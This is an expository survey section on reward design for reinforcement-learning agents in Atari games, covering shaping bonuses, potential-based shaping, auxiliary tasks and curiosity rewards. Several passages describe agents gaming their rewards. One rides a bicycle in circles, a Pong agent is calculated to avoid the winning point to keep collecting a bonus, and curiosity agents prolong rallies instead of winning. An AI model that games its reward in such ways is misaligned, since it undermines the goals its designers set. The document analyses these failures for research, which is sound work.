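Neither close-match agent did what its designers wanted. The left agent kept the score closer on average but usually lost. The right agent usually won, by an average of about four points. To compare agents with different rewards, Muszyński and Wang define "happiness" as how far an agent's total reward lies between the worst possible total (0%) and the best (100%). The score-trained agents reached 95% and 99% on their own reward, while the close-match agents reached only 67% and 63% on theirs. The score-trained agents would have reached 51% and 55% on the close-match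 reward without any training for it.

Muszyński and Wang attribute the difficulty to a reward that depends on the running score. At 5–5, hitting the ball past the opponent puts the agent one point ahead, as intended. At 6–5, the same shot makes the lead too large, even if the ball and paddles are in the same positions. When the game score is the reward, the shot earns the same amount in both cases.

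The four agents then played 100 matches in each pairing of a left player with a right player:

| Left player | Right player | Won by left | Won by right | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-trained | Score-trained | 91% | 9% | 10.80–5.29 |
| Close-match | Close-match | 3% | 97% | 3.50–10.93 |
| Score-trained | Close-match | 51% | 49% | 9.44–8.96 |
| Close-match | Score-trained | 40% | 60% | 8.92–9.05 |

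The right score-trained agent had beaten the hand-coded opponent by a larger margin than the left one had, yet it lost 91% of its matches against the left one. The two agents trained to keep matches close played the most one-sided matches of all, and again the agent with the higher reward in the earlier tests lost. Muszyński and Wang conclude that doing very well against the hand-coded opponent is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the agent has learned to beat that particular opponent.

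Four agents are weak evidence for a general rule. A simpler explanation for the result between the close-match agents is that the right agent was probably the better player, since it won 91% of its test matches and the left agent won 16%. The result between the score-trained agents is harder to explain by a difference in skill. It fits the finding by Tampuu and colleagues that an agent trained against Pong's built-in opponent did badly against new opponents.

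### Survival time as part of a grade

When players are too weak to be distinguished by score, measuring how long they last can help grade them. In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen vision-language models on ten multi-agent games, including Atari Pong. In Pong, each model played ten games against the built-in opponent, and a game ended when one side had three points. Many models never scored, so Xu and colleagues combined points, weighted at 0.9, with the number of steps survived, weighted at 0.1. They scaled the results so that random play gets 0 and a strong reinforcement-learning agent gets 100.

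OpenAI's o3 had the highest grade, 8.6, of which 6.0 came from winning two points in ten games and 2.6 from survival time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won one point but lasted longer, so 3.5 of its 6.5 came from survival time. The other thirteen models won no points, so their grades, which ran from 2.9 down to −0.9, depended entirely on how long they lasted. A negative grade means that a model lost faster than random play did.

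Misreading the screen was only part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 86.5% of the elements in a separate test on Pong screens, which asked about details such as object positions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play better. The more recent benchmark by Fu and colleagues leaves out Pong, and because its runs have a fixed length, a model that survives longer gets no extra time to score. They measure performance by the native score and check that each game can distinguish between the models. The best model must, for example, beat random play by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

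Survival time is only useful for grading weak players. A player that returned every ball without trying to score would outlast an agent that won quickly, even though the winning agent is better at Pong. The low weight Xu and colleagues gave survival time limits this problem for the models they tested. A single point in ten games adds 3.0 to a model's grade, slightly more than the 2.9 earned by the longest-surviving model that scored no points.

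## Bonuses added to the score

Including survival time in an agent's grade doesn't affect how it plays, but adding a similar bonus to the training reward does, because the agent changes its play to collect it. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) supplemented the score reward in Breakout with a bonus whenever the paddle was directly under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. After 12,000 training iterations, their agent scored more than 120 points, over three times as many as an agent trained on the score alone. By 36,000 iterations the two agents were level, and after 100,000 the agent with the added terms was worse.

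### Fast at first, then behind

Both agents learned with A3C. Each iteration covered 128 frames, so the early lead came at about 1.5 million frames and the later deficit at about 13 million. To award the bonus, Kaplan and colleagues wrote a program that found the ball and the paddle by matching them to stored images. The bonus alone sped up early learning, and adding the penalty sped it up further. The penalty explicitly punishes losing a life, which DQN training on Breakout does indirectly by ending the episode at each lost life.

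Kaplan and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. In later rounds the ball moves faster than the paddle can, so staying under it becomes less useful. Breakout also rewards every broken brick, so an agent trained on the score learns quickly without help.

The first explanation could account for both the lead disappearing and the agent falling behind, while the second accounts only for the lead disappearing. When the ball moves faster than the paddle, a good player moves to where the ball will land, which often means leaving the spot beneath it. The bonus still rewards staying beneath the ball, by the same amount whether the ball is about to land or is at the top of the screen. But Kaplan and colleagues don't report the size of the bonus or any repeated runs, so some of the final gap may be due to chance.

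Kaplan and colleagues got very different results in Montezuma's Revenge. In this platform game, the player must climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull to reach a key, which gives the first points. An agent trained on the score alone still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames, and usually died almost at once. When they rewarded the agent for reaching places they had picked by hand, it averaged 400 points and regularly got out of the first room.

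They then replaced the hand-picked places with a list of English instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key". A separate network, trained on 15,000 labelled frames from their own play, detected whether the last two frames satisfied the current instruction. If they did, the agent received a small bonus and the next instruction. This agent scored 500 after 10 million frames and 3,500 after 60 million, while the best entry on a public leaderboard had scored 2,500.

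Kaplan and colleagues warn that this comparison is uneven because their agent could also read instructions telling it where to go next. They mention another agent that scored 6,600 in 100 million frames with a curiosity bonus and no instructions. The comparison with their own score-only agent is more informative, because that agent needed some bonus to learn anything.

The games differ in how often they award points and in how their bonuses work. The agent earns the bonus for each instruction once, then moves on to the next instruction, but it keeps earning the Breakout bonus for as long as the paddle stays under the ball. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) draws the same distinction. An agent can't collect a one-time milestone bonus more than once, although the bonus may still change which route it prefers. A bonus on every step can favour longer episodes and discourage the agent from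 finishing.

### A bonus for every hit in Pong

A repeated bonus can stop an agent from finishing a match, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a designer keeps the score reward in Pong and adds a bonus c each time the agent hits the ball. Assume for simplicity that the agent plays perfectly. At each hit, it can either return the ball safely and hit it again one interval later, or play a shot that is certain to win the point one interval later. After it wins a point, the first hit of the next rally comes after one more interval. The match ends when the agent has 21 points.

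Let an interval be 25 decisions, or about 1.7 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward one interval away is multiplied by g = 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. If the agent needs one more point, the two choices at the moment of a hit are worth

endless rally = c + cg + cg² + … = c/(1 − g)

winning shot = c + g

The endless rally is worth more if c is above 1 − g, or about 0.22. When the agent needs more than one point, a winning shot makes it give up only one bonus. It receives 1 instead of c at the next interval, and the bonuses resume one interval later. Winning the point is therefore better whenever c is below 1.

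| Bonus per hit | Endless rally | Winning shot, two points needed | Winning shot, one point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.64 | 1.28 |
| 1.2 | 5.40 | 5.25 | 1.98 |

The middle column of winning shots assumes that the agent makes the better choice at the last point. At c = 0.1 the agent plays to win throughout, and at c = 1.2 it never tries to score. At c = 0.5 it scores 20 points as fast as it can and then avoids scoring the 21st, because winning would end the bonuses. If a frame limit then stopped the match, the agent would have 20 of a possible 21 points, and its average score would look excellent even though it had never won a match.

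A smaller bonus is enough to make a more far-sighted agent refuse the last point. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls from 0.22 to about 0.025. DQN's reward clipping can also raise the bonus by accident. If the designer adds the bonus c before clipping, every positive reward becomes 1, so even a bonus of 0.01 per hit counts as much as a point.

The calculation only shows which behaviour the reward favours, and a trained agent might not behave that way. Real agents sometimes miss, so every extra hit risks conceding a point, and no shot is certain to win. The network would also have to treat the same shot as good at 19 points and bad at 20, a kind of distinction that Muszyński and Wang's close-match agents had trouble making.

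Brown University (2024) uses a similar case to warn its reinforcement learning students. If a robot footballer receives an added reward for getting the ball, the accumulated reward for touching it can outweigh the reward for scoring.

### Potential-based shaping

In the best-known case, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simple example in which the agent loses 1 for every step and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns a net 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If a step back also subtracts 3, the agent loses 2 on each round trip, the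 same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the score reward is called *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add this much to its return:

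[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes. After T steps, only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, the first term vanishes. It also vanishes in a game that never ends, provided the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards 0. The total is then −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

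Ng and colleagues' own proof, as Klassen presents it, uses the value of each action. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. It also lowers the values under any fixed policy by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that lack this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. A bonus without this form can still be harmless in a particular game, as the hit bonus of 0.1 is in the Pong example.

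Kaplan and colleagues' idea for Breakout fits the formula easily. Let d be the horizontal distance between paddle and ball as a fraction of the court's width, and let Φ = 1 − d during play and 0 once the episode has ended. With γ = 0.99, the table compares the resulting reward with a plain bonus of 0.1 for each step under the ball:

| Event | Potential-based reward | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The distance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 | +0.094 | 0 |
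| The distance grows from 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.105 | 0 |
| The paddle stays directly under the ball | −0.01 | +0.1 |
| The episode ends with the ball 0.3 away | −0.7 | 0 |

The potential-based reward is positive when the agent approaches the ball and negative when it moves away. Staying under the ball gives a slightly negative reward. With the plain bonus, an agent that stays under the ball indefinitely adds 10 to its return, as much as breaking ten bricks immediately under clipped rewards. Whatever the agent does, the potential-based rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which lies between −1 and 0.

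The designer has to add these rewards after clipping the score. Otherwise, clipping changes the first row to +1 and the next three to −1, and the terms no longer cancel.

### What the theorem leaves open

The cancellation depends on the potential being 0 when an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes episodes that stop at a time limit. If the designer doesn't set the potential to 0 there, γᵀΦ(last state) stays in the return. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that in a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, this term is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential.

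The leftover matters more in short episodes. If training on Breakout ends an episode at each lost life, a life of 50 decisions leaves about 60% of the final potential in the return. The potential in the table is never negative, so the leftover is larger the sooner the episode ends. Omitting the last row would therefore give the agent a small reward for losing the ball early.

Even when episode endings are handled correctly, the theorem concerns only which policy is best, not how soon an agent finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent that starts with the potential added to its value estimates and trains on the original reward makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, which the agent must unlearn if it is bad. *Policy-Invariant Reward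 Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful places.

A good potential can also fail if its zero is in the wrong place. In Breakout, Φ = −d and Φ = 1 − d rank the paddle's positions the same way. But when the agent loses the ball at a distance of 0.3, the first gives a reward of +0.3 and the second gives −0.7. The difference cancels over a whole episode, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned this, and with Φ = −d its largest immediate reward may come from losing the ball.

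*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* works out such a case for an agent that must reach a goal without touching lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the longest distance is 1. Halfway to the goal, a step forward gives a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava gives 0.5. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is still the same whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal, so the agent can learn to prefer the goal only from the task's own reward.

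Müller and Kudenko tested the effect in Cart Pole, where an agent slides a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. This is similar to rewarding a Pong agent for each step in play. They trained DQN agents with a potential based on the pole's angle and shifted it up or down by a constant. Some shifts helped the agents learn faster and reach a better policy than without shaping, but any shift that raised the reward on ordinary steps left their performance close to zero. This may be because, with γ = 0.99, a shift that adds 1 to the reward on each ordinary step also gives the agent about 100 when the pole falls.

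In a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step, even the theoretically recommended shift gave mixed results across runs that had the same reward and therefore the same best policy. In some runs, the agent found the goal very quickly. In others, it kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode, and it did not find the goal within 250,000 steps.

Müller and Kudenko also show that a smoothly varying potential always gives some small changes a reward with the wrong sign. In the Breakout example, a paddle with a potential of 0.9 must close the gap by more than 0.9% of the court's width in one decision to receive a positive reward. That is about one and a half pixels on a screen 160 pixels wide, so the problem would seldom matter there, but it would matter more in a game where progress comes in tiny steps.

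### Potentials that change during training

A designer needs to know something about a game to write a potential for it, and much recent work tries to remove that requirement. Klassen's slides give the ideal potential as the return the best policy would get from each state, but nobody knows that return before solving the game. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of that return, multiplied by a constant η. The potential therefore improves as the agent learns, and the change to DQN takes one line of code.

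They trained agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each, with five runs per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. Shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in six. These counts use the best of six values of η for each game, so they include some lucky runs as well as real improvements.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the method converges when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. On Atari they tested values from 0.5 to 10, and about 2 worked best overall. The gain in these games is therefore an experimental finding that the convergence proof doesn't explain.

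Other designers use pretrained models to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to guide the potential and refines it throughout training. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result, which extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* takes a potential from a language model, but its pilot ran without the shaping reward to save computation, so it gives no evidence on learning speed. Both use the model's output only within the shaping formula, unlike methods in which a language model writes the reward code freely.

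*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training. One problem it identifies as unresolved is how fast a reward can change before the learner becomes unstable. Each time the potential changes, some of what the agent has learned no longer matches the reward it receives.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the hardest Atari test of these guarantees so far. It tests several ways of adding a curiosity bonus, known to help in Montezuma's Revenge, without changing the best policy. All the earlier methods scored lower than the plain bonus, although for one of them the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

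One method gives the agent bonuses throughout an episode and cancels them all with a penalty on the last step, but the agent never scored a point. The last step is heavily discounted, so cancelling an early bonus takes a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. Cancelling each bonus after a fixed delay worked better, and the best delay was a single step, which leaves little of the bonus to guide the agent.

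Another method shrinks the bonus steadily until it reaches zero halfway through training. Its agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus ran out, and never recovered. This is a problem for the idea that a bonus can be a temporary aid, because the agents needed it to keep scoring, even though they could in principle have gone on playing as they had learned to.

Forbes and colleagues propose adjusting the bonus only where it would change the agent's choice. Their agent keeps separate estimates of future points and future bonuses. If an action looks worse than the current policy on points but better once the bonus counts, the method lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. Because the estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues phased the correction in, and this version beat the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). The method's guarantee assumes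 that the estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy.

### Separate tasks with their own outputs

A designer can avoid the problem of weighing bonuses against points by giving the extra tasks their own outputs, as Jaderberg and colleagues did in UNREAL. Training lowers a sum of errors:

L = L(A3C) + λ₁L(value replay) + λ₂L(pixel control) + λ₃L(reward prediction)

Besides pixel control (changing the picture) and predicting the next reward, UNREAL has a third task, value replay, which trains the estimate of future points again on recent stored gameplay. The weights λ set how strongly each task affects learning.

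All the tasks share the convolutional layers, which turn the image into a more compact description. Pixel control also shares the LSTM, a memory component that carries information from earlier frames. Only the first term, L(A3C), directly trains the output that chooses the agent's moves, and it uses only the game's own reward. A Pong agent with a separate output for the hit bonus of 0.5 would therefore have no incentive to avoid winning the 21st point.

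The extra tasks still affect the shared layers, however. As Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge, the network has to balance performance on the game against performance on the other tasks. If those tasks demand too much of the shared layers, the agent can play worse even though its objective is still the score. Jaderberg and colleagues used smaller weights for pixel control on Atari than in their mazes because the amount the picture changes varies so much between Atari games.

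In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) question whether learning to change pixels helps an agent much with scoring. Their auxiliary task is to reach particular screens that the agent has already seen. A separate branch of the network takes in the current screen and a goal screen, and estimates the value of each action for reaching the goal. The agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step that doesn't reach it. The goals come from the agent's 2,000 best episodes, so they tend to lie on the way to a high score.

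The acting policy again learns only from the game's reward, this time with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Veeriah and colleagues trained each agent on 49 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three runs per game. The first two rows below summarise all 49 games, and the rest give scores in selected ones:

| | A2C alone | With pixel control | With reward prediction | With many goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
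| Median, % of human score | 32.8 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 42.3 |
| Games above 50% of human score | 21 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 18.6 | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| Breakout | 359.7 | 362.6 | 250.5 | 486.8 |
| Star Gunner | 18,729.5 | 2,739.7 | 4,369.5 | 44,002.3 |
| Boxing | 20.1 | 42.1 | 25.9 | 1.8 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The many-goals agent did best overall, but each extra task greatly lowered the score in at least one game. Reward prediction cut the Pong agent's score by more than half, and many-goals learning reduced the Boxing agent's score almost to zero. An extra task can therefore lower the score an agent reaches within a fixed amount of training, even if the agent still chooses its actions to maximize the score. These results come from only three runs per game, and Veeriah and colleagues chose the weight of the many-goals task using seven of the same 49 games, including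 Atlantis, where the many-goals agent's score rose nearly twelvefold.

Pixel control helps much less in Veeriah and colleagues' experiments than UNREAL's results would suggest. UNREAL's median of 250% of human performance came from three extra tasks combined. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried 50 training settings on each game and plotted the average of the best three agents, while Veeriah and colleagues used one setting for all games. Because of these differences, the two medians can't be compared directly.

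Veeriah and colleagues also tried learning the goals first and the score afterwards. For the first million of 10 million steps, the agent pursued randomly chosen goal screens and ignored the score. It then trained on the game's reward alone, starting with the layers it had learned. The median was 39.2%, against 32.8% for an agent that trained on the score throughout. In Breakout the agent reached 472.7, almost as much as when it learned the goals alongside the score.

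Neither arrangement helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where all the agents averaged between 2 and 4 points. When the extra tasks run in parallel, the acting policy still depends on points that it almost never finds, and better vision doesn't guide it to them. Kaplan and colleagues' agent reached 3,500 points because its bonuses did affect its choice of moves.

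## Curiosity in place of the score

Kaplan and colleagues' agent found its way around Montezuma's Revenge because people had told it where to go. A *curiosity reward* requires no such directions, because the agent computes it from its own errors in predicting the next screen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone, without the game score or a signal that a game had ended. The agents still outscored random play in about three quarters of 48 Atari games. In Pong, they learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win.

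### From prediction error to reward

The agent computes its reward in four steps:

1. A network φ turns the current screen x into an encoding, which is a list of 512 numbers.
2. The agent chooses an action a, and a second network f predicts the encoding of the next screen from the current encoding and the action.
3. The next screen x′ appears, and φ encodes it too.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual encoding:

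r = ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²

Suppose an encoding had only two numbers. If f predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the next screen's encoding is (0.6, 0.2), the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The network f trains on the same experience, so after many similar moves it might predict (0.5, 0.3), which would reduce the reward to 0.02. The agent then gets more reward by going somewhere f predicts less well. Burda and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, to keep the rewards on a steady scale. They trained the policy on 128 copies of the game running at once, using PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

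The choice of φ decides which errors count. Burda and colleagues wanted an encoding that stays the same during training, is small enough to predict, and keeps everything important on the screen. None of their four candidates clearly has all three properties:

| Encoding | How it works | Stable | Compact | Keeps what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Uses the screen itself | Yes | No | Yes |
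| Random features | Passes the screen through a network with random weights that never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | Learns to work out which action led from one screen to the next | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | Learns to compress the screen and reconstruct it | No | Yes | Yes |

Pixels worked badly in every game tested, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. Pong's ball, for example, matters to the game but covers very few pixels. Inverse-dynamics features concentrate on things the agent controls, such as its paddle, but may leave out things it can't affect immediately. The autoencoder was somewhat unstable, so Burda and colleagues used only random and inverse-dynamics features on the full set of games. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random ones in 55% of those games, a small advantage over features from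 an untrained network. The advantage was clearer in Super Mario Bros., where inverse-dynamics features helped an agent trained on a daytime level learn a night-time one, and random features did not.

### Why the end of the game gives the goal away

A learning algorithm normally counts the return after the end of a game as zero. A reward equal to a squared error is never negative, so it gives the agent a reason to stay alive whatever the error measures. Even a constant reward of 1 per step, which contains no information about the game, has this effect. With γ = 0.99, an agent that survives indefinitely has a return of 100, and one whose game has just ended has a return of 0.

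Burda and colleagues point out that this constant reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, because the agent can survive only by returning the ball, and the ball breaks bricks. An agent with a curiosity reward and an end-of-game signal might therefore do well there even if curiosity contributes nothing. A constant negative reward would instead teach the agent to end the game quickly.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal, so that the return runs on from one game into the next. A constant reward then adds up to the same return, 100, whether the agent lives or dies. With a curiosity reward, dying still lowers the return, but only because it takes the agent back to an opening screen that it already predicts well. The agents did learn to avoid dying. According to Burda and colleagues, earlier experiments without a score had neglected the effect of the end-of-game signal.

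### More points than random play

Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more points than random play in 75% of the 48 games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. A figure caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Random play is a weak standard for comparison, but in some games the agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on points.

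Curiosity worked well in Breakout because hitting bricks also produces unfamiliar screens. Each broken brick changes the wall, and the remaining pattern becomes more complicated as play continues. When the lives run out, the wall returns to its original, predictable form. Breaking bricks and staying alive therefore both increase the curiosity reward.

In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because points have little to do with what the agent explores, or because it explores badly. The first reason seems likely in Ice Hockey, where conceding a goal lowers the agent's score but can change the screen as much as scoring one.

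The difference between seeking novelty and scoring points is clearest in Pong, where the agent's games against the built-in opponent kept getting longer after its score had levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximising the number of bounces rather than the score.

Burda and colleagues then put a curiosity-trained agent on both sides of the court. The two paddles shared the first layers of one network but had separate action outputs. Rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The agent had learned to keep the ball in play without being rewarded for it. Tampuu and colleagues had needed to penalise every lost ball to get long rallies, and their agents then delayed serving. Curiosity should discourage such delays, since a court where nothing moves is easy to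 predict. But Burda and colleagues plotted only the length of the games, without counting hits or serving time, so we can't tell how much of each game was play.

### Points where the novelty is

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to points because game designers guide players by rewarding them for reaching new things. An agent that looks for new things therefore collects points as a by-product.

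Results from Montezuma's Revenge support this. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a different curiosity reward, RND, which doesn't involve predicting the future. One network with fixed random weights encodes the current screen, and a second network learns to reproduce its output. The reward is the second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the network trains on them. Without the score, one agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and four runs out of five reached a best score of 6,700. Exploring can raise the score because the agent needs keys to open doors, and the game gives points for keys. But the scores were not consistently high, because the agent had no reason to keep collecting the same objects once they became familiar, even though a key was still worth the same number of points.

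The explanation works less well for games in which points come from repetition. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity*, trained agents on four kinds of curiosity reward without the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, where most points come from eating rows of identical pellets, the four averaged between 291 and 607 points, compared with 307 for random play and 6,952 for a human. In Alien, RND scored 206, slightly below random play's 228. These are also popular games made by human designers, so curiosity seems to need a more specific kind of game, one in which scoring takes the player somewhere new.

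The failure in Atlantis may instead be due to the agent. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports surprisingly good results there from an agent trained only on another kind of intrinsic reward (a reward the agent generates for itself), so such an agent can evidently score points in the game. The same agent did poorly in Pitfall, where rewards are very sparse.

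Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, provide a more direct comparison. They recorded 100 million frames of play from each of several agents in three Atari games. Two of the agents used curiosity rewards: ICM, which predicts the next screen using inverse-dynamics features, and RND. The table gives the average score per step over the whole of training:

| Game | Random play | Score only | ICM only | RND only | Score and ICM | Score and RND |
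|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.764 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 1.738 | 1.099 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.216 | 1.062 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, both agents that never received the score earned more points than the agent trained on it. In Seaquest, where the player shoots sharks and rescues divers, those two agents did about as well as random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the result depended on the kind of curiosity.

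### Correlations with score and with human play

Matusch and colleagues collected these recordings to compare intrinsic rewards without training a new agent on each one. They added a fourth game, Minecraft, which is three-dimensional, and set the task of chopping down trees. Seven agents played each Atari game, including one that moved at random and one that did nothing. Five agents played Minecraft, for a total of 26 agent-environment pairs.

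They shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey, so that they could count how often each screen occurred. From the counts they computed three measures for each pair:

- *Input entropy* is high when an agent sees many different screens and sees them about equally often.
- *Information gain* estimates how much the agent's experience reveals about which screen follows which action.
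- *Empowerment* measures how strongly the agent's actions influence the next screen.

They also measured similarity to human play, as the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. The correlations across all 26 pairs were:

| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
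| Similarity to human play | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The score correlated with human similarity at 0.67. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic rewards over the score to designers who want agents to behave like human players.

The sample is too small to rank the three measures. The 26 pairs come from seven agents and four games, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with score would run from about 0.19 to 0.77 for input entropy and from 0.03 to 0.69 for empowerment. Matusch and colleagues say that the correlations within single games are not statistically significant.

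The agent that does nothing also strongly affects the correlation between input entropy and human similarity, because it has the lowest values of both in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlation is 0.83 across all seven agents but 0.05 when recalculated from the published values without the idle agent. Excluding this agent also lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest and from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect only that moving agents see more of what people see than one that stands still.

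The correlation with score also depends on how information gain is defined. Matusch and colleagues tried four versions and report the one that counts each distinct transition between screens once, on the grounds that these games are nearly deterministic. Counting every repetition instead changes the correlation from 0.49 to −0.44. The human similarity values are very low, at most 3.5% in Breakout, and it is unclear what instructions the human players received.

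### The noisy television

A prediction error can stay high because the agent has seen too little or because the outcome is random. If the outcome is random, more practice doesn't reduce the error, and an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep collecting the reward forever. In the standard thought experiment, such an agent stays in front of a television that shows random pictures and keeps changing channels.

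Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in their games, so they tested for it in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Trained on that reward alone, the agent never found the goal, but with curiosity added it typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

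The experiment shows that the problem is real but not that it affects ordinary Atari games. The console has no randomness of its own, so an Atari screen is usually far more predictable than a randomly chosen television picture.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, brought the television to Atari by adding actions that did nothing in the game but replaced the screen with a random photograph. The curiosity method that had scored highest in ordinary Space Invaders lost 100% of its score. Hou and colleagues' own method rewards the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for error:

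r = expected error before the latest update − error now

Both errors are on a logarithmic scale. A random photograph is as hard to predict after an update as before, so the reward averages near zero. This agent's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man.

RND instead tries to solve the problem by giving the second network a target that depends only on the current screen, so there is always a right answer to learn. Random pictures can still attract the agent because the second network has not been trained on each new one.

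Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that better learning would not remove an agent's attraction to random displays. In their example, an agent must choose at the start between finding out whether an alarm will ever ring and switching on a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds for the display, so it learns nothing by watching it. Under a standard reward for surprise, every optimal policy chooses the display.

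### Curiosity added to the score

Most researchers use curiosity to help an agent find points, so they add it to the score reward. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) added a bonus based on prediction errors in 14 Atari games. Agents with the bonus learned faster overall, but in Q\*bert the bonus lowered the score. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a bonus proportional to 1/√(N + 0.01), where N is an estimate of how often the agent had seen similar screens. This bonus led to rapid progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

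In a side experiment, Burda and colleagues added 0.01 times their curiosity reward to the score in five games where points are rare. They report an improvement in four. The table gives results for four of the five games after 100 million frames, averaged over three runs, with standard errors:

| Game | Score only | Score plus curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 999 ± 221 | 1,165 ± 54 |
| Venture | 0 ± 0 | 416 ± 416 |
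| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,783 ± 692 | 2,505 ± 5 |
| Private Eye | 5,020 ± 395 | 3,037 ± 952 |

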